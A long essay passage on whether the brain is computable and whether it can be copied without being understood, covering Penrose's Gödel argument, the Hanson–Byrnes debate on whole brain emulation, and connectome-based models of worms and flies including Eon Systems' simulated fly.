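The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human understanding must depend on physical processes that no computer can simulate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff later proposed that these processes are quantum events in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

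The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam made before Lucas's paper appeared, is that the mathematician can see only that if the rules are consistent, the unprovable statement is true. A computer can prove that conditional too. To conclude that the statement is true, the mathematician has to know that the rules are consistent.

For example, Blanchard and colleagues describe a machine with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and stops if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops, but nobody can prove from ZF that it never stops. Most mathematicians are confident that it never does, largely because people have used ZF for about a century without finding a contradiction. A computer could draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. People also make mistakes about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years on a logical foundation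 for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that it contained a contradiction.

The physics is in doubt as well. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that quantum states of the kind Penrose needs would break down in the brain in less than a trillionth of a second, far too fast to influence a neuron. Hameroff and others dispute the figure, but nobody has shown that such states play a part in thinking. Claude's contribution to the Riemann proof makes it harder to believe that deep mathematics requires something no computer has, although a defender of Penrose could credit the crucial insights to Alpöge.

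The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to Gödel. Gizmodo quotes Nicolelis as saying, "The brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it." Nicolelis argues that the important features of consciousness come from unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells, and compares the brain to the stock market, which nobody can predict by computation.

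Even if the brain is unpredictable, it may still be computable. A process is computable if a computer can work out each step from the one before, and many computable processes are unpredictable in practice. The weather, like the brain, is nonlinear, and a tiny error in today's measurements ruins a forecast for next month. Computers can still simulate realistic storms, even though they can't predict the storm that will arrive. Likewise, a simulated brain might soon diverge from the original and still think perfectly well.

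Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel gave a better reason in *The Relativistic Brain* (2015). They argue that the brain works partly through continuously varying electromagnetic fields, which a digital machine can only approximate. But brain tissue is warm and noisy, and random fluctuations already blur very small differences. An approximation whose errors are smaller than the noise should be good enough, unless the brain somehow depends on differences smaller than its own noise.

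### Which arguments would stop an engineer

Hayek's argument rules out only complete understanding by one person, which isn't needed to build an artificial mind. If McGinn's argument is correct, nobody could explain experience, but that wouldn't rule out building a machine with every human ability.

If Lucas, Penrose or Nicolelis were right, engineers could not build a human-level mind on an ordinary computer, but that wouldn't rule out every artificial mind. Brains are physical objects, so engineers could try to use the same non-computable process in some other device. Nicolelis's claim that "no engineering" can reproduce the brain therefore goes well beyond the reasons offered for it.

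Whether inscrutable mechanisms matter depends on what the engineer is trying to make. Copying Thompson's circuit from its wiring diagram, but leaving out the gates that weren't connected to anything, would have produced a worse circuit, and the engineer would not have known why. But an engineer who only wanted to tell the two tones apart would not have needed to study Thompson's circuit at all.

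## Whether a brain can be copied without being understood

If a computer can do what a brain does, someone might be able to copy a brain without explaining how it works. The economist Robin Hanson expects this to work, but Steven Byrnes thinks that anyone who copies a human brain will first have had to work out what most of its parts are for. Both would start by mapping a human connectome, and they disagree only about what has to happen next.

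### What counts as a copy

A programmer can make an old video game playable on a new computer by simulation or emulation. Simulating the game means watching it, guessing its rules and writing a new game that looks the same. An emulator is software that does to its memory whatever the old processor did to its own, so it can run the original game, including bugs the programmer never noticed. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson applies the same comparison to brains, because a programmer can write an emulator without knowing how the old software works.

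Emulations can copy a machine at different levels of detail. The model of the 6502 chip that Jonas and Kording used tracks every transistor, whereas most game emulators copy only what each instruction does to the chip's memory.

Sandberg and Bostrom define emulation more strictly than simulation. Suppose a brain is in state x, a rule f turns its current state and input into its next state, and a function g turns its state into outputs such as movements. A model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. The model simulates the brain if it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f when each state of the model is paired with one state of the brain. This condition excludes a model whose internal steps are unrelated to the brain's and which relies on G to make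 the output look right. Since no model could match a chaotic brain exactly for long, they also suggest a softer test, in which the model's errors only have to be smaller than the brain's own noise.

By this standard, the language model trained on a diary is only a simulation, however well it writes.

Zanichelli and colleagues try to make the definition practical by describing a "minimal brain emulation". They grade models on seven features, using a scale that starts at pure simulation.

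| Feature | Pure simulation | In between | Row labelled "minimal brain emulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or invented | Statistical rules from partial maps | Complete, verified connectome |
| Extent | Small circuit | Roughly the whole brain | Roughly the whole body |
| Cell types | One | Several | Many, possibly including non-neuronal cells |
| Plasticity | None | Some changes in synapse strength | Full, including growth and loss of connections |
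| Neurons | – | Single points that spike | Several compartments each |
| Neuromodulation | None | One or more modulators | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Time steps | None, or just "before" and "after" | Fast enough for spikes | Microseconds or less |

A model could have all of this and still be a bad copy, for instance if half its synapses had the wrong strength. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness as a separate question, which they would settle by comparing the model's predictions with the living brain.

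### From tissue to a running model

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model, with checks at every stage.

A scan of dead tissue doesn't record activity, so the copy would lose whatever the brain was holding as a pattern of firing, and would probably have amnesia for the time just before the scan. This loss needn't stop the copy from working, since people have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity had stopped for a while.

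To translate the scan into a model, software traces the neurons, finds the synapses, identifies each cell's type and estimates the numbers the model needs, such as the strength of each synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom consider these estimates the hardest and least understood step. For example, some synapses are "silent" because they lack a certain receptor, and under an electron microscope they look the same as working ones. A scan would have to detect the receptor, or the model would contain connections the brain wasn't using.

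The running model also needs a simulated or robotic body and surroundings for the body to sense and act on. People who can't sense or move much start to think and perceive worse within a few days, and a faithful copy presumably would too.

The last step is to compare the copy with the original. Showing that the model produces generic brain activity, such as the slow waves of sleep, is easiest. Reproducing the full range of behaviour and learning that is normal for the species is harder, and reproducing the habits and memories of one individual is harder still. Researchers could test for individual memories by training a snail before scanning it. The emulated snail should then respond as the real one learned to.

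### Why it might work

Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that if the parts and their local rules are right, the behaviour of the whole will follow. For example, some rhythm across the cortex might turn out to be essential for thinking. If it results from the properties of individual neurons, a correct model of those neurons will produce it, even if no one knew it mattered.

Copying a brain without understanding it works only if some level of detail is sufficient. Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition scale separation: what happens at a large scale doesn't depend on the particulars at a much smaller one. Computers have scale separation, since a program runs the same way whatever the individual electrons are doing. Turbulent fluids lack it because small eddies affect large ones. If brains were like turbulent fluids at every scale, whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

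Most participants at a 2007 workshop in Oxford guessed that the level of detail needed to emulate a brain lies between spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside small compartments of each cell. Two thought that early emulations might need finer detail, down to the states or locations of protein complexes. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the computing power required rises from 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for spiking neurons to 10²² for compartments with ion channels and 10⁴³ for individual molecules.

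In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a written discussion with Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart, the researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, gives a reason to think that a copyist could ignore most of what is inside each brain cell. People react quickly, so each neuron involved must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse, so everything else has to be electrical, and voltage differences exist only across membranes. Fast thinking must therefore depend on membranes and synapses. Dalrymple adds that membranes contain dozens of important kinds of protein, and thinks there is about a 70% chance that measuring them will be a serious obstacle.

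Hanson makes a more general argument in the blog post *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a reply to the writer Tim Lee. Lee had pointed out that engineers can emulate a computer because its designers specified which details matter. Nobody wrote such a specification for the brain, so a modeller has to guess what to leave out. Lee expected the small errors to grow until the model was useless, as they do in long-range weather forecasts.

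Hanson replied that a brain, unlike the weather, exists to process signals. Any signal processor has far more physical details than signals, and it can work reliably only if those details mostly don't interfere. Evolution must therefore have kept the brain's signals largely separate from the tissue's other activity. Someone copying a brain needs to learn only how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Hanson's evidence was that 200,000 people already had artificial ears, and that brains keep working after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug that interferes with their chemistry. Hanson aimed only for a copy good enough to do most jobs.

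The artificial ears are weaker evidence than they look. Their designers knew that the inner ear sorts sound by pitch, and they built a device that does the same without modeling the ear's cells one by one. The users' living brains also learn, over months, to interpret the crude signal. The point about drugs is better, but a drug temporarily alters an otherwise correct brain, whereas a copy might have permanent errors in every part.

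Thompson's chip shows that a circuit produced by selection can use stray physical effects, but Thompson tested it in very uniform conditions. Brains have had to work through fevers, hunger and injury, so there is good reason to expect them to depend less on chance details of their surroundings.

Lee also complained that Hanson had changed his claim from simply scanning and porting a brain to working out what its signals are. Hanson answered that the only understanding required was a decent model of each cell type as a signal processor. If so, the dispute depends largely on how many cell types there are and how hard each one is to model.

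### Three awkward pieces of brain

Byrnes spends much of his time trying to work out what particular parts of the brain are for. He expects copying a brain without that knowledge to fail, and he gives several examples of why.

One example comes from breastfeeding. About 9,000 neurons in a rat's hypothalamus make the hormone oxytocin. They normally fire one to three times a second, out of step with one another. But while the pups suckle, the neurons all fire together about every five minutes, each in a burst of 50 to 150 spikes. These bursts send a pulse of oxytocin into the blood, which triggers the release of milk.

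The oxytocin neurons' job, firing together in bursts to release milk, is easy to describe and would be easy to program. Finding out how they do it took decades, although the neurons are unusually accessible and the researchers knew exactly what they wanted to explain. *Emergent Synchronous Bursting of Oxytocin Neuronal Network* (2008), by Gareth Leng and colleagues, describes a model that reproduces the bursts. Dendrites normally receive signals, but in these neurons they also release oxytocin, which spreads through the tissue and excites neighbouring oxytocin neurons, so that they release more. The dendrites also release endocannabinoids, which damp down the cells' inputs. Experiments support the oxytocin feedback. According to a 2021 review, *The interplay between glutamatergic circuits and oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus*, extra oxytocin in the brain makes the bursts larger and more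 frequent, and a drug that blocks its receptor stops both the bursts and the release of milk.

Someone who copied the neurons but assumed that they influence each other only through ordinary synapses would have ended up with 9,000 neurons that never synchronised, and might not have noticed that anything was missing. But the example also supports Sandberg and Bostrom, because once the modellers had included the right interactions between cells, the bursts appeared without anyone programming them in.

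Byrnes's next example is taste aversion. An animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food. As Byrnes describes it, the aversion doesn't form if the sickness comes within minutes, or days later. In 2015 Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a likely mechanism in the insular cortex, a region that handles taste. A new taste sets off two chemical processes inside its neurons, both starting after 15 to 30 minutes. One lasts until about three hours after the taste, and the other until about eight. Presumably a nausea signal that arrives during this period can still affect how the neurons respond to that taste.

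A researcher who related these neurons' activity only to the previous few seconds of input would get results that made no sense, because their activity also depends on an earlier meal. Dalrymple's argument from reaction times doesn't help here because it applies only to fast processes. An emulation that couldn't learn to avoid bad food might still be very useful, but Byrnes suspects that similar slow processes matter for ordinary thought. For instance, people seem to find an idea easier to use if they last thought about it three hours ago rather than yesterday.

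The last example is the triad, a synapse that joins three neurons instead of two. In the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, an incoming fibre can connect to the dendrites of two cells at once, while one of those dendrites also sends signals to the other. A model in which dendrites only receive signals would get this wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom already list such arrangements among the things that software would have to recognise in a scan, so triads alone don't defeat the plan. Byrnes worries about how many other oddities there are.

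### How many kinds of part?

Byrnes thinks the brain may have about as many kinds of low-level parts as functional circuits. People often assume that copying a brain is easier than explaining it because they think the brain builds an enormous variety of circuits from a few kinds of neuron. If it did, it would make sense to study those neurons.

Byrnes argues that there are at most hundreds or a few thousand functional components to explain in the brain, because people have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which have to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain's built-in design. Meanwhile, the low-level parts keep turning out to be more varied than expected. Some receptors open a channel and let charge through, which is easy to model. Others start a chain of chemical reactions that can change almost anything about the cell, including how it learns and which genes it uses, over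 almost any length of time. Anyone copying a brain would have to trace those reactions in every type of neuron that has them.

The gene count is a rough guide at best, because the same 20,000 genes also have to specify the low-level parts and because genes work in combinations. Sandberg and Bostrom mention a family of at least 143 ion-channel genes whose products combine and change in ways that could yield ten times as many variants. The number of kinds of circuit could multiply in the same way.

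Byrnes has a better argument, which is that mistakes in a model of a circuit are hard to correct without knowing what the circuit does. Someone who knows can tell whether the model works, and can judge whether an omitted detail matters or replace the whole circuit with something simpler. Without that knowledge, a researcher whose model fails to match the brain can't tell whether the cause is a missing chemical, a bad measurement or a wrong equation.

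Hanson could reply that researchers can test each cell type separately, without waiting for the whole brain to fail. They can, but they would have to know which conditions to vary. The oxytocin neurons would have passed any test that left out oxytocin, and the taste neurons would have passed any test that lasted only a minute.

Sandberg and Bostrom concede part of this, writing that brain emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", because people need theories to decide which data are relevant and to recognise success. They expect emulation to require a broad understanding of the brain at the level of cells, but far less than a full explanation of thought. Byrnes expects it to require an understanding of most of the brain's circuits.

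### More than a wiring diagram

In *Everything and More* (Journal of Philosophy, 2022), Eric Mandelbaum objects that much of what makes a person who they are isn't in the connectome. Neuromodulators can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, or switch a whole circuit off. In *C. elegans*, they act on every neuron and synapse. Hormones such as testosterone affect behaviour too, and a drug can make someone sleepy, calm or excited within minutes, probably without changing any of their connections. A copy made from the wiring alone would therefore leave out moods and motives.

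This is a strong objection to copying only the connectome, but few serious plans now propose that. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it "very likely" that an emulation would need to include neuromodulators that nobody had yet discovered, but they thought these would add only minor difficulty once known.

Mandelbaum anticipates that defenders of copying will add finer detail, and argues that this defeats the purpose. Copying was attractive because it seemed to require little knowledge, and each finer level of detail requires more. A copy that had to be accurate molecule by molecule would be hopeless as an engineering project.

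Simulating a brain at a deeper level takes more data and computing power, an estimated 10⁴³ FLOP/s for individual molecules, but not necessarily more understanding. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that understanding is harder at higher levels, because the physics of molecules is well known and the purpose of a brain region often isn't. Copying is difficult at the levels in between, where there is too much chemistry to ignore or to simulate atom by atom, so someone has to decide which of it matters.

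Mandelbaum also considers the theory, which the philosopher Ned Block has defended, that consciousness depends on the brain's particular biology. If that is right, a software copy might feel nothing. Mandelbaum suggests that it might then want nothing either, and so never do anything. This last step doesn't work against a full emulation. A model that reproduces the brain's causes and outputs would send the same commands to its muscles as the brain would, whether or not it felt anything, so a copy that did nothing would fail the comparison with the original.

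### Rules for firing and rules for learning

Researchers know much more about how neurons fire than about how they learn. To study firing, they can inject current into a neuron, record what it does over the next few milliseconds, and repeat this thousands of times in an afternoon. They have had good equations for the spike since 1952.

Learning takes minutes to weeks, so to find its rules, a researcher would need to know the state of a synapse before and after, and what happened in between. But the microscopes that show synapses in full detail require dead tissue, so researchers can examine each synapse only once. They can measure living neurons in a dish repeatedly, but these may not behave as they would in a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom count about 200 chemicals involved in plasticity. Many may be back-ups for a few basic functions, in which case a simple model might do, but nobody knows.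 Sleep, stress and hormones also affect what a brain retains, so even a complete record of its spikes would leave out some of the causes of learning.

In one popular learning rule that modellers use, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires a few milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires just after. Such rules reproduce what happens when experimenters stimulate neurons in particular patterns, but nobody knows whether they hold for the ordinary activity of a living brain. A rule that works over milliseconds also can't by itself explain how a brain learns to connect a meal with nausea three hours later.

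Mistakes in a learning rule are also likely to do more harm than mistakes in a firing rule. The effect of a model neuron firing slightly late may disappear in the noise, but if its synapses strengthen slightly too readily, the errors add up from day to day, and the copy could gradually turn into someone else or stop working.

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to keep every synapse fixed. Such a copy could still use whatever the original had learned, and could hold a thought for a while as a pattern of activity. But it couldn't form lasting memories or learn new skills. Sandberg and Bostrom expect "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia", the inability to form new memories. Dalrymple says any uploading process he knows of would probably have this result.

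People usually compare a brain copy with fixed synapses to Henry Molaison, the patient known as H.M., who could form almost no new memories of facts or events after brain surgery in 1953. But the copy would be more impaired than Molaison, who could still learn some skills, such as drawing while looking in a mirror, because most of his brain remained plastic.

How much fixed synapses would limit a copied brain depends on the job. In the comments on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, readers considered a mathematics competition champion copied just before an exam. The copy might well score about the same as the original, since its connections already hold the years of practice. A copied physicist with fixed synapses could explain existing theories but could hardly spend months building a new one, because that requires learning from each step before taking the next.

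### Training a copy instead

Some people who want to copy brains would avoid these difficulties by training a network. For a mouse, they would put cameras and sensors all over its cage and body, build a simulated mouse in a simulated cage, and train an artificial network to control it until it behaved like the real animal. With data from enough mice, they could train another network to predict the controller's weights from a brain scan. They could also train on recordings of neural activity, which would make the result a digital twin, a model that predicts how a particular brain will respond. They would not strictly need to know what an oxytocin receptor does, though some knowledge of the brain would help them choose a network that learns efficiently.

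This would produce a simulation unless the training happened to recover the brain's own causes, which isn't guaranteed. Many different networks can fit the same recordings, just as many settings of a lobster's circuit produce the same rhythm. Thiergart worries that training would find something that looks right from outside but works differently inside and behaves unpredictably in new situations. Recordings of neurons are better than a diary because they are closer to the causes of behaviour, but they don't remove the problem.

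Ordinary emulations face it too. One participant in the same discussion feared "endless parameter-fiddling" in which a very good fit hides a bad model.

Experimenters can catch more wrong models by testing them on situations kept out of the training data, or by silencing the same neurons in the model and the animal and checking whether both go wrong in the same way. Zanichelli and colleagues want far more experiments of the second kind, because passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters.

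Sandberg has suggested a way to check the copying method, which he calls a neural pretty printer. Researchers would start with an artificial network whose workings they already know, convert it into realistic model neurons, fold these into a piece of simulated tissue and generate the images a microscope would take of it. Then they would test whether their software could recover the original network from the images. A failure would show that the method doesn't work even when nothing is missing from the data. Success would be less conclusive, because the simulated tissue contains only the kinds of parts its makers thought to include.

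## What models built from brain maps and recordings have shown

Nobody has emulated a whole brain, not even a worm's, but researchers have built partial models of several animals' brains and compared them with the living animals. Some start from a connectome (a wiring diagram of the brain), others from recordings of active neurons, and a few use both. The comparisons give a fair idea of how much modellers can learn from a wiring diagram about what a brain will do, and how much they have to find out in other ways.

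### Forty years with the worm's wiring

The worm *C. elegans* has had a connectome since 1986, far longer than any other animal. That map was rougher than its reputation suggests. John White's team spent 15 years on it, tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed micrographs, and pieced it together from five animals, including a larva and a male. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* points out that it left a major gap in the wiring of the ventral cord, which people had tried to fill by assuming that some neurons were typical of others. Later maps are better, and they show that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

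Modellers knew very little about how each neuron behaves, which was a bigger problem than gaps in the map. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the worm from its ion channels upwards. Researchers had measured only a few of those channels, so the modellers had to borrow values from other species. Their simulated worm can crawl, but in the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass only from the nervous system to the body, so the worm can't sense what it is doing.

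BAAIWorm, which a team led by Lei Ma published in December 2024, closes that loop. The simulated worm has 96 muscles and moves through a virtual fluid that contains a food gradient. What it senses changes its neurons' activity, which changes how its muscles contract and therefore what it senses next. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes the network as the worm's entire nervous system of 302 neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues count 136 in the model. The team checked five model neurons against electrical recordings and assigned values to the rest according to their function. Software then adjusted the connections until the correlations between the neurons' activity roughly matched those in real worms.

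The simulated worm zigzags towards food as a real one does. It had trouble moving forwards when the team removed either its synapses or its gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells). Its activity matches recordings partly because the team fitted the connections to produce that match. The zigzag is a better test of the model, but it is the only behaviour the model reproduces. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* describes another model, which uses the complete connectome and can also reverse, turn and avoid things. Real worms also sleep, look for mates and learn which smells go with food. No worm model that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides.

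### How well the worm's wiring predicts its activity

An unusually direct experiment showed that this omission matters a great deal. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, bred worms whose neurons can be activated with light and glow when active. They held each worm still under a microscope, activated a single neuron every 30 seconds, and watched which other neurons responded. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. By their strict criteria, 1,310 of the tested pairs (6%) were functionally connected, meaning that activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

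They then tried to predict these responses from the connectome. They built a model with connection strengths from the connectome, used gene expression to work out which connections excite and which inhibit, and activated the model's neurons one at a time. The predictions were roughly right, in that pairs predicted to respond strongly tended to respond more than the others.

But the model was bad at predicting the size of each response. It scored below 0 on R², a common measure of fit on which a perfect prediction scores 1 and guessing the average every time scores 0. Randi and colleagues then let software choose the best strength and sign for every wired connection, without adding connections. The fit improved but was still poor.

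The model's assumptions about how quickly neurons respond and how they combine their inputs may be partly responsible. However, many pairs of neurons that are directly wired together reliably failed to affect each other, and that result doesn't depend on any model.

Other pairs of neurons communicate without synapses. A neuron called RID has few outgoing synapses, and the model predicted that activating it would have no effect on the neuron types URX, ADL and AWB, but all three responded strongly. They have receptors for neuropeptides that RID releases, and the responses shrank or vanished in mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs that seem to communicate only in this way, and some do so in less than a second. Biologists had mostly thought of neuropeptides as slow background influences, but here they carried signals between neurons as synapses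 do.

The worms in this experiment were immobilised, and the added genes made them sluggish. Even when free, they crawled at no more than a fifth of their usual speed. It is unclear how far the result applies to larger animals. A molecule can drift across a worm's head quickly, but a mammal's brain is so much bigger that drifting signals may be slower, weaker or more local.

The measured responses predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the connectome did, whether the researchers used simple synapse counts or the full model. This may be the most useful finding for anyone modelling a worm.

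### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly's connectome has turned out to predict more, at least for a few circuits. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled all 127,400 neurons that proofreaders had finished in FlyWire, the connectome of a female fly's brain. The model is about as simple as a spiking model can be:

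1. Every neuron is a single point. Its voltage, v, rests at −52 millivolts, and its firing threshold is −45.
2. The strength of the connection from one neuron to another, w, is the number of synapses between them multiplied by 0.275 millivolts.
3. If the sending neuron is inhibitory, w is negative. Software predicts which chemical each neuron releases from microscope images of its synapses, and the modellers treat two of those chemicals, GABA and glutamate, as inhibitory.
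4. When a neuron fires, w is added to a quantity g in each neuron it connects to. This g pulls the voltage up or down and then fades.

Between spikes, two equations govern each neuron:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

With these values, a single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through at least about 160 synapses. Neurons in the model therefore usually need to receive several spikes close together in order to fire.

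Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the 0.275 millivolts, and took the others from the connectome or earlier studies of flies. They chose 0.275 millivolts so that making the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube), to about 80% of its maximum rate.

A first test showed that the details of the wiring mattered. With the real connectome, activating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire every time. With the connection strengths randomly shuffled, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

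The researchers then compared the model with living flies. In the model, they activated each of 106 types of neuron from the feeding region. They also bred flies in which light activates the same type, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted that 11 types would move it, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did.

Across this and their other experiments, 91% of 164 predictions were right. That figure slightly overstates the model's skill, because most neurons don't move the proboscis. Answering "no" for all 106 types would have been right 87% of the time, compared with 95% for the model. On the other 58 predictions, the model was right 84% of the time, which is still good for a model with one adjusted number.

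The most convincing results were unexpected. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to slightly salty food. The model predicted that activating them would discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from eating something very sweet. Experiments confirmed both predictions. The model was also tested on two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae that have many synapses onto the same neuron in the grooming circuit, 103 from one group and 78 from the other. In real flies, only the first group strongly activated that neuron, as the model had predicted, although a researcher going by synapse counts alone would expect both groups to activate it.

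Shiu and colleagues' model leaves out neuropeptides, gap junctions, hunger, learning and the shapes of neurons. Its neurons are silent until something activates them, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. Silencing a neuron that is already silent does nothing, so the model does badly on circuits that work by releasing a neuron from inhibition. It also failed on a cell type called Usnea, which real flies need for normal feeding. When the researchers disabled in those cells a gene needed to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as though Usnea had been silenced.

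The model also depends on a few assumptions that could have been made differently. When Shiu and colleagues assumed that glutamate excites neurons instead of inhibiting them, the model no longer predicted that bitter tastes stop a fly from feeding. But changing its one adjustable parameter by 30% lowered the accuracy only to between 85% and 88%.

Wiring predicts much more in the fly than in the worm, but the two tests were very different. Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of every response across most of the worm's head. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about short pathways from a sense organ to a movement, and they warn that the firing rates in their model are unlikely to be accurate. The worm also relies unusually heavily on neuropeptides. A fairer comparison would require activating the fly's neurons one by one and measuring the responses across the brain,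 which nobody has done.

### Wiring plus a task

Modellers can sometimes fill in what a connectome leaves out if they know what a circuit is for. Lappalainen and colleagues did this in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024). The fly's visual system repeats nearly the same circuit hundreds of times, once for each small patch of the visual field, so they could build a network of about 45,000 neurons from detailed maps of a small region.

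In their model network, researchers fixed which neurons connect, how many synapses each connection has, and whether it excites or inhibits. They left 734 numbers free, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types. They then trained the network on clips from an animated film, adjusting those numbers until an added readout could estimate how each part of the picture was moving.

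The training used no recordings of neural activity, but the model neurons came to behave like the real ones. Some types responded to brightening light and others to dimming light, and types T4 and T5 responded to movement in particular directions, as they do in living flies. The match depended strongly on having the right wiring and signs.

This is encouraging for people who want to model a brain without recording every neuron, but Lappalainen and colleagues had to know that the circuit detects motion. For most of the human brain, nobody can state the task precisely enough to train a network on it. Steven Byrnes similarly argues that a modeller needs to know what a circuit does.

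### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats. An announcement that Human Progress reposted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* described the behaviours as "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". Philip Shiu, who led the work on the fly brain model, is Eon's head of engineering.

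Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest and describes the fly as a combination of parts that other researchers had already published.

| Part of the simulated fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Brain | Shiu and colleagues' model, based on the connectome |
| Vision | Lappalainen and colleagues' model, which had little effect on behaviour |
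| Body | NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a fly |
| Leg movements | Controllers trained separately to imitate walking flies |
| Links between brain and body | Chosen by hand |

Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes information between the body and the brain model. If a leg touches something sweet, the program activates the brain model's sugar neurons. It then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. One type sets the walking speed, two steer, and another starts grooming. The motor neuron MN9 triggers feeding.

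A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, and they act in combination. They send signals to the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which turns those signals into movements of each leg. The brain model has no nerve cord, so the separately trained controllers control the legs instead. Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

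The comparison is reasonable, and it also shows how little of the movement came from the connectome. The brain model influenced when the fly turned, groomed or ate, but it did not compute how to walk. Someone also had to decide how much each descending neuron should affect the body, based on earlier experiments on those neurons. If a person connects a neuron known for steering to the steering controls, the fly's steering isn't strong evidence about the rest of the brain model.

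In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu concedes that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and says that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington published *The digital sphinx*, a deliberately absurd experiment in which they connected a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body and got the body to walk.

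The worm's brain was a network based on its connectome, with every connection fixed. This network received information from the simulated fly's body. An artificial neural network then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The researchers trained only this second network, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for getting closer to a goal, in this case reproducing the movements of real walking flies.

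A worm has no legs, so its nervous system did not evolve to control six of them. The walking looked realistic because the trained network had learned to produce it from whatever signals it received. Brunton and colleagues suggest that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well in place of the worm's brain. Engineers use random networks this way in a technique called reservoir computing. The fixed network turns its inputs into many different changing signals, and a trained network learns which combination of them gives the desired output.

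Lifelike movement alone is very weak evidence that a brain model is right. The important test is whether the movement gets worse when someone replaces the brain model with a wrong one. Shiu and colleagues did this test for feeding by shuffling the connection strengths, and their model passed. Eon's account of the walking fly doesn't include such a test.

Brunton's team didn't do the test either. Reviewers for the journal eLife asked them to try a shuffled connectome, a random network and a simpler source of signals, but the published version includes none of these. One reviewer pointed out that the worm's brain may have helped. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, walking is also rhythmic, and the trained network might have used a rhythm that the worm's circuits produce. If so, it would be harder to get a worm's brain to make the fly do something less repetitive, such as finding its way by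 sight.

It is also unclear how closely the sphinx resembles Eon's fly. The Transmitter reports that Eon used reinforcement learning to join the parts together, but Eon says it chose the links by hand and trained the leg controllers by imitation. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that Eon hadn't published enough detail for anyone to tell whether its model was more accurate than a random network.

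The same weakness affected most of the fly demonstrations that spread online in September 2026. Janelia had released a connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which has about 166,000 neurons and includes the nerve cord that Eon's model lacked. Within weeks, people posted videos of "fly brains" playing the games Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber, controlling a robot and trading cryptocurrency.

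The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked for the code behind these projects. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), he concludes that most of those with code available don't show a full loop from sensation to action. The Beat Saber player's creator said it had been overtrained on a single song and couldn't play others, so it barely used what it saw. In some projects, a flexible trained program on top of the connectome produced most of the behavior. In others, people used backpropagation to train through the connectome itself, and Mineault considers the wiring "beside the point" there too.

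Mineault still thinks the male connectome could greatly change fly simulation, because a modeller can now follow signals from the brain to the neurons that move the legs. But getting a full loop to work without altering the connectome remains a research problem.

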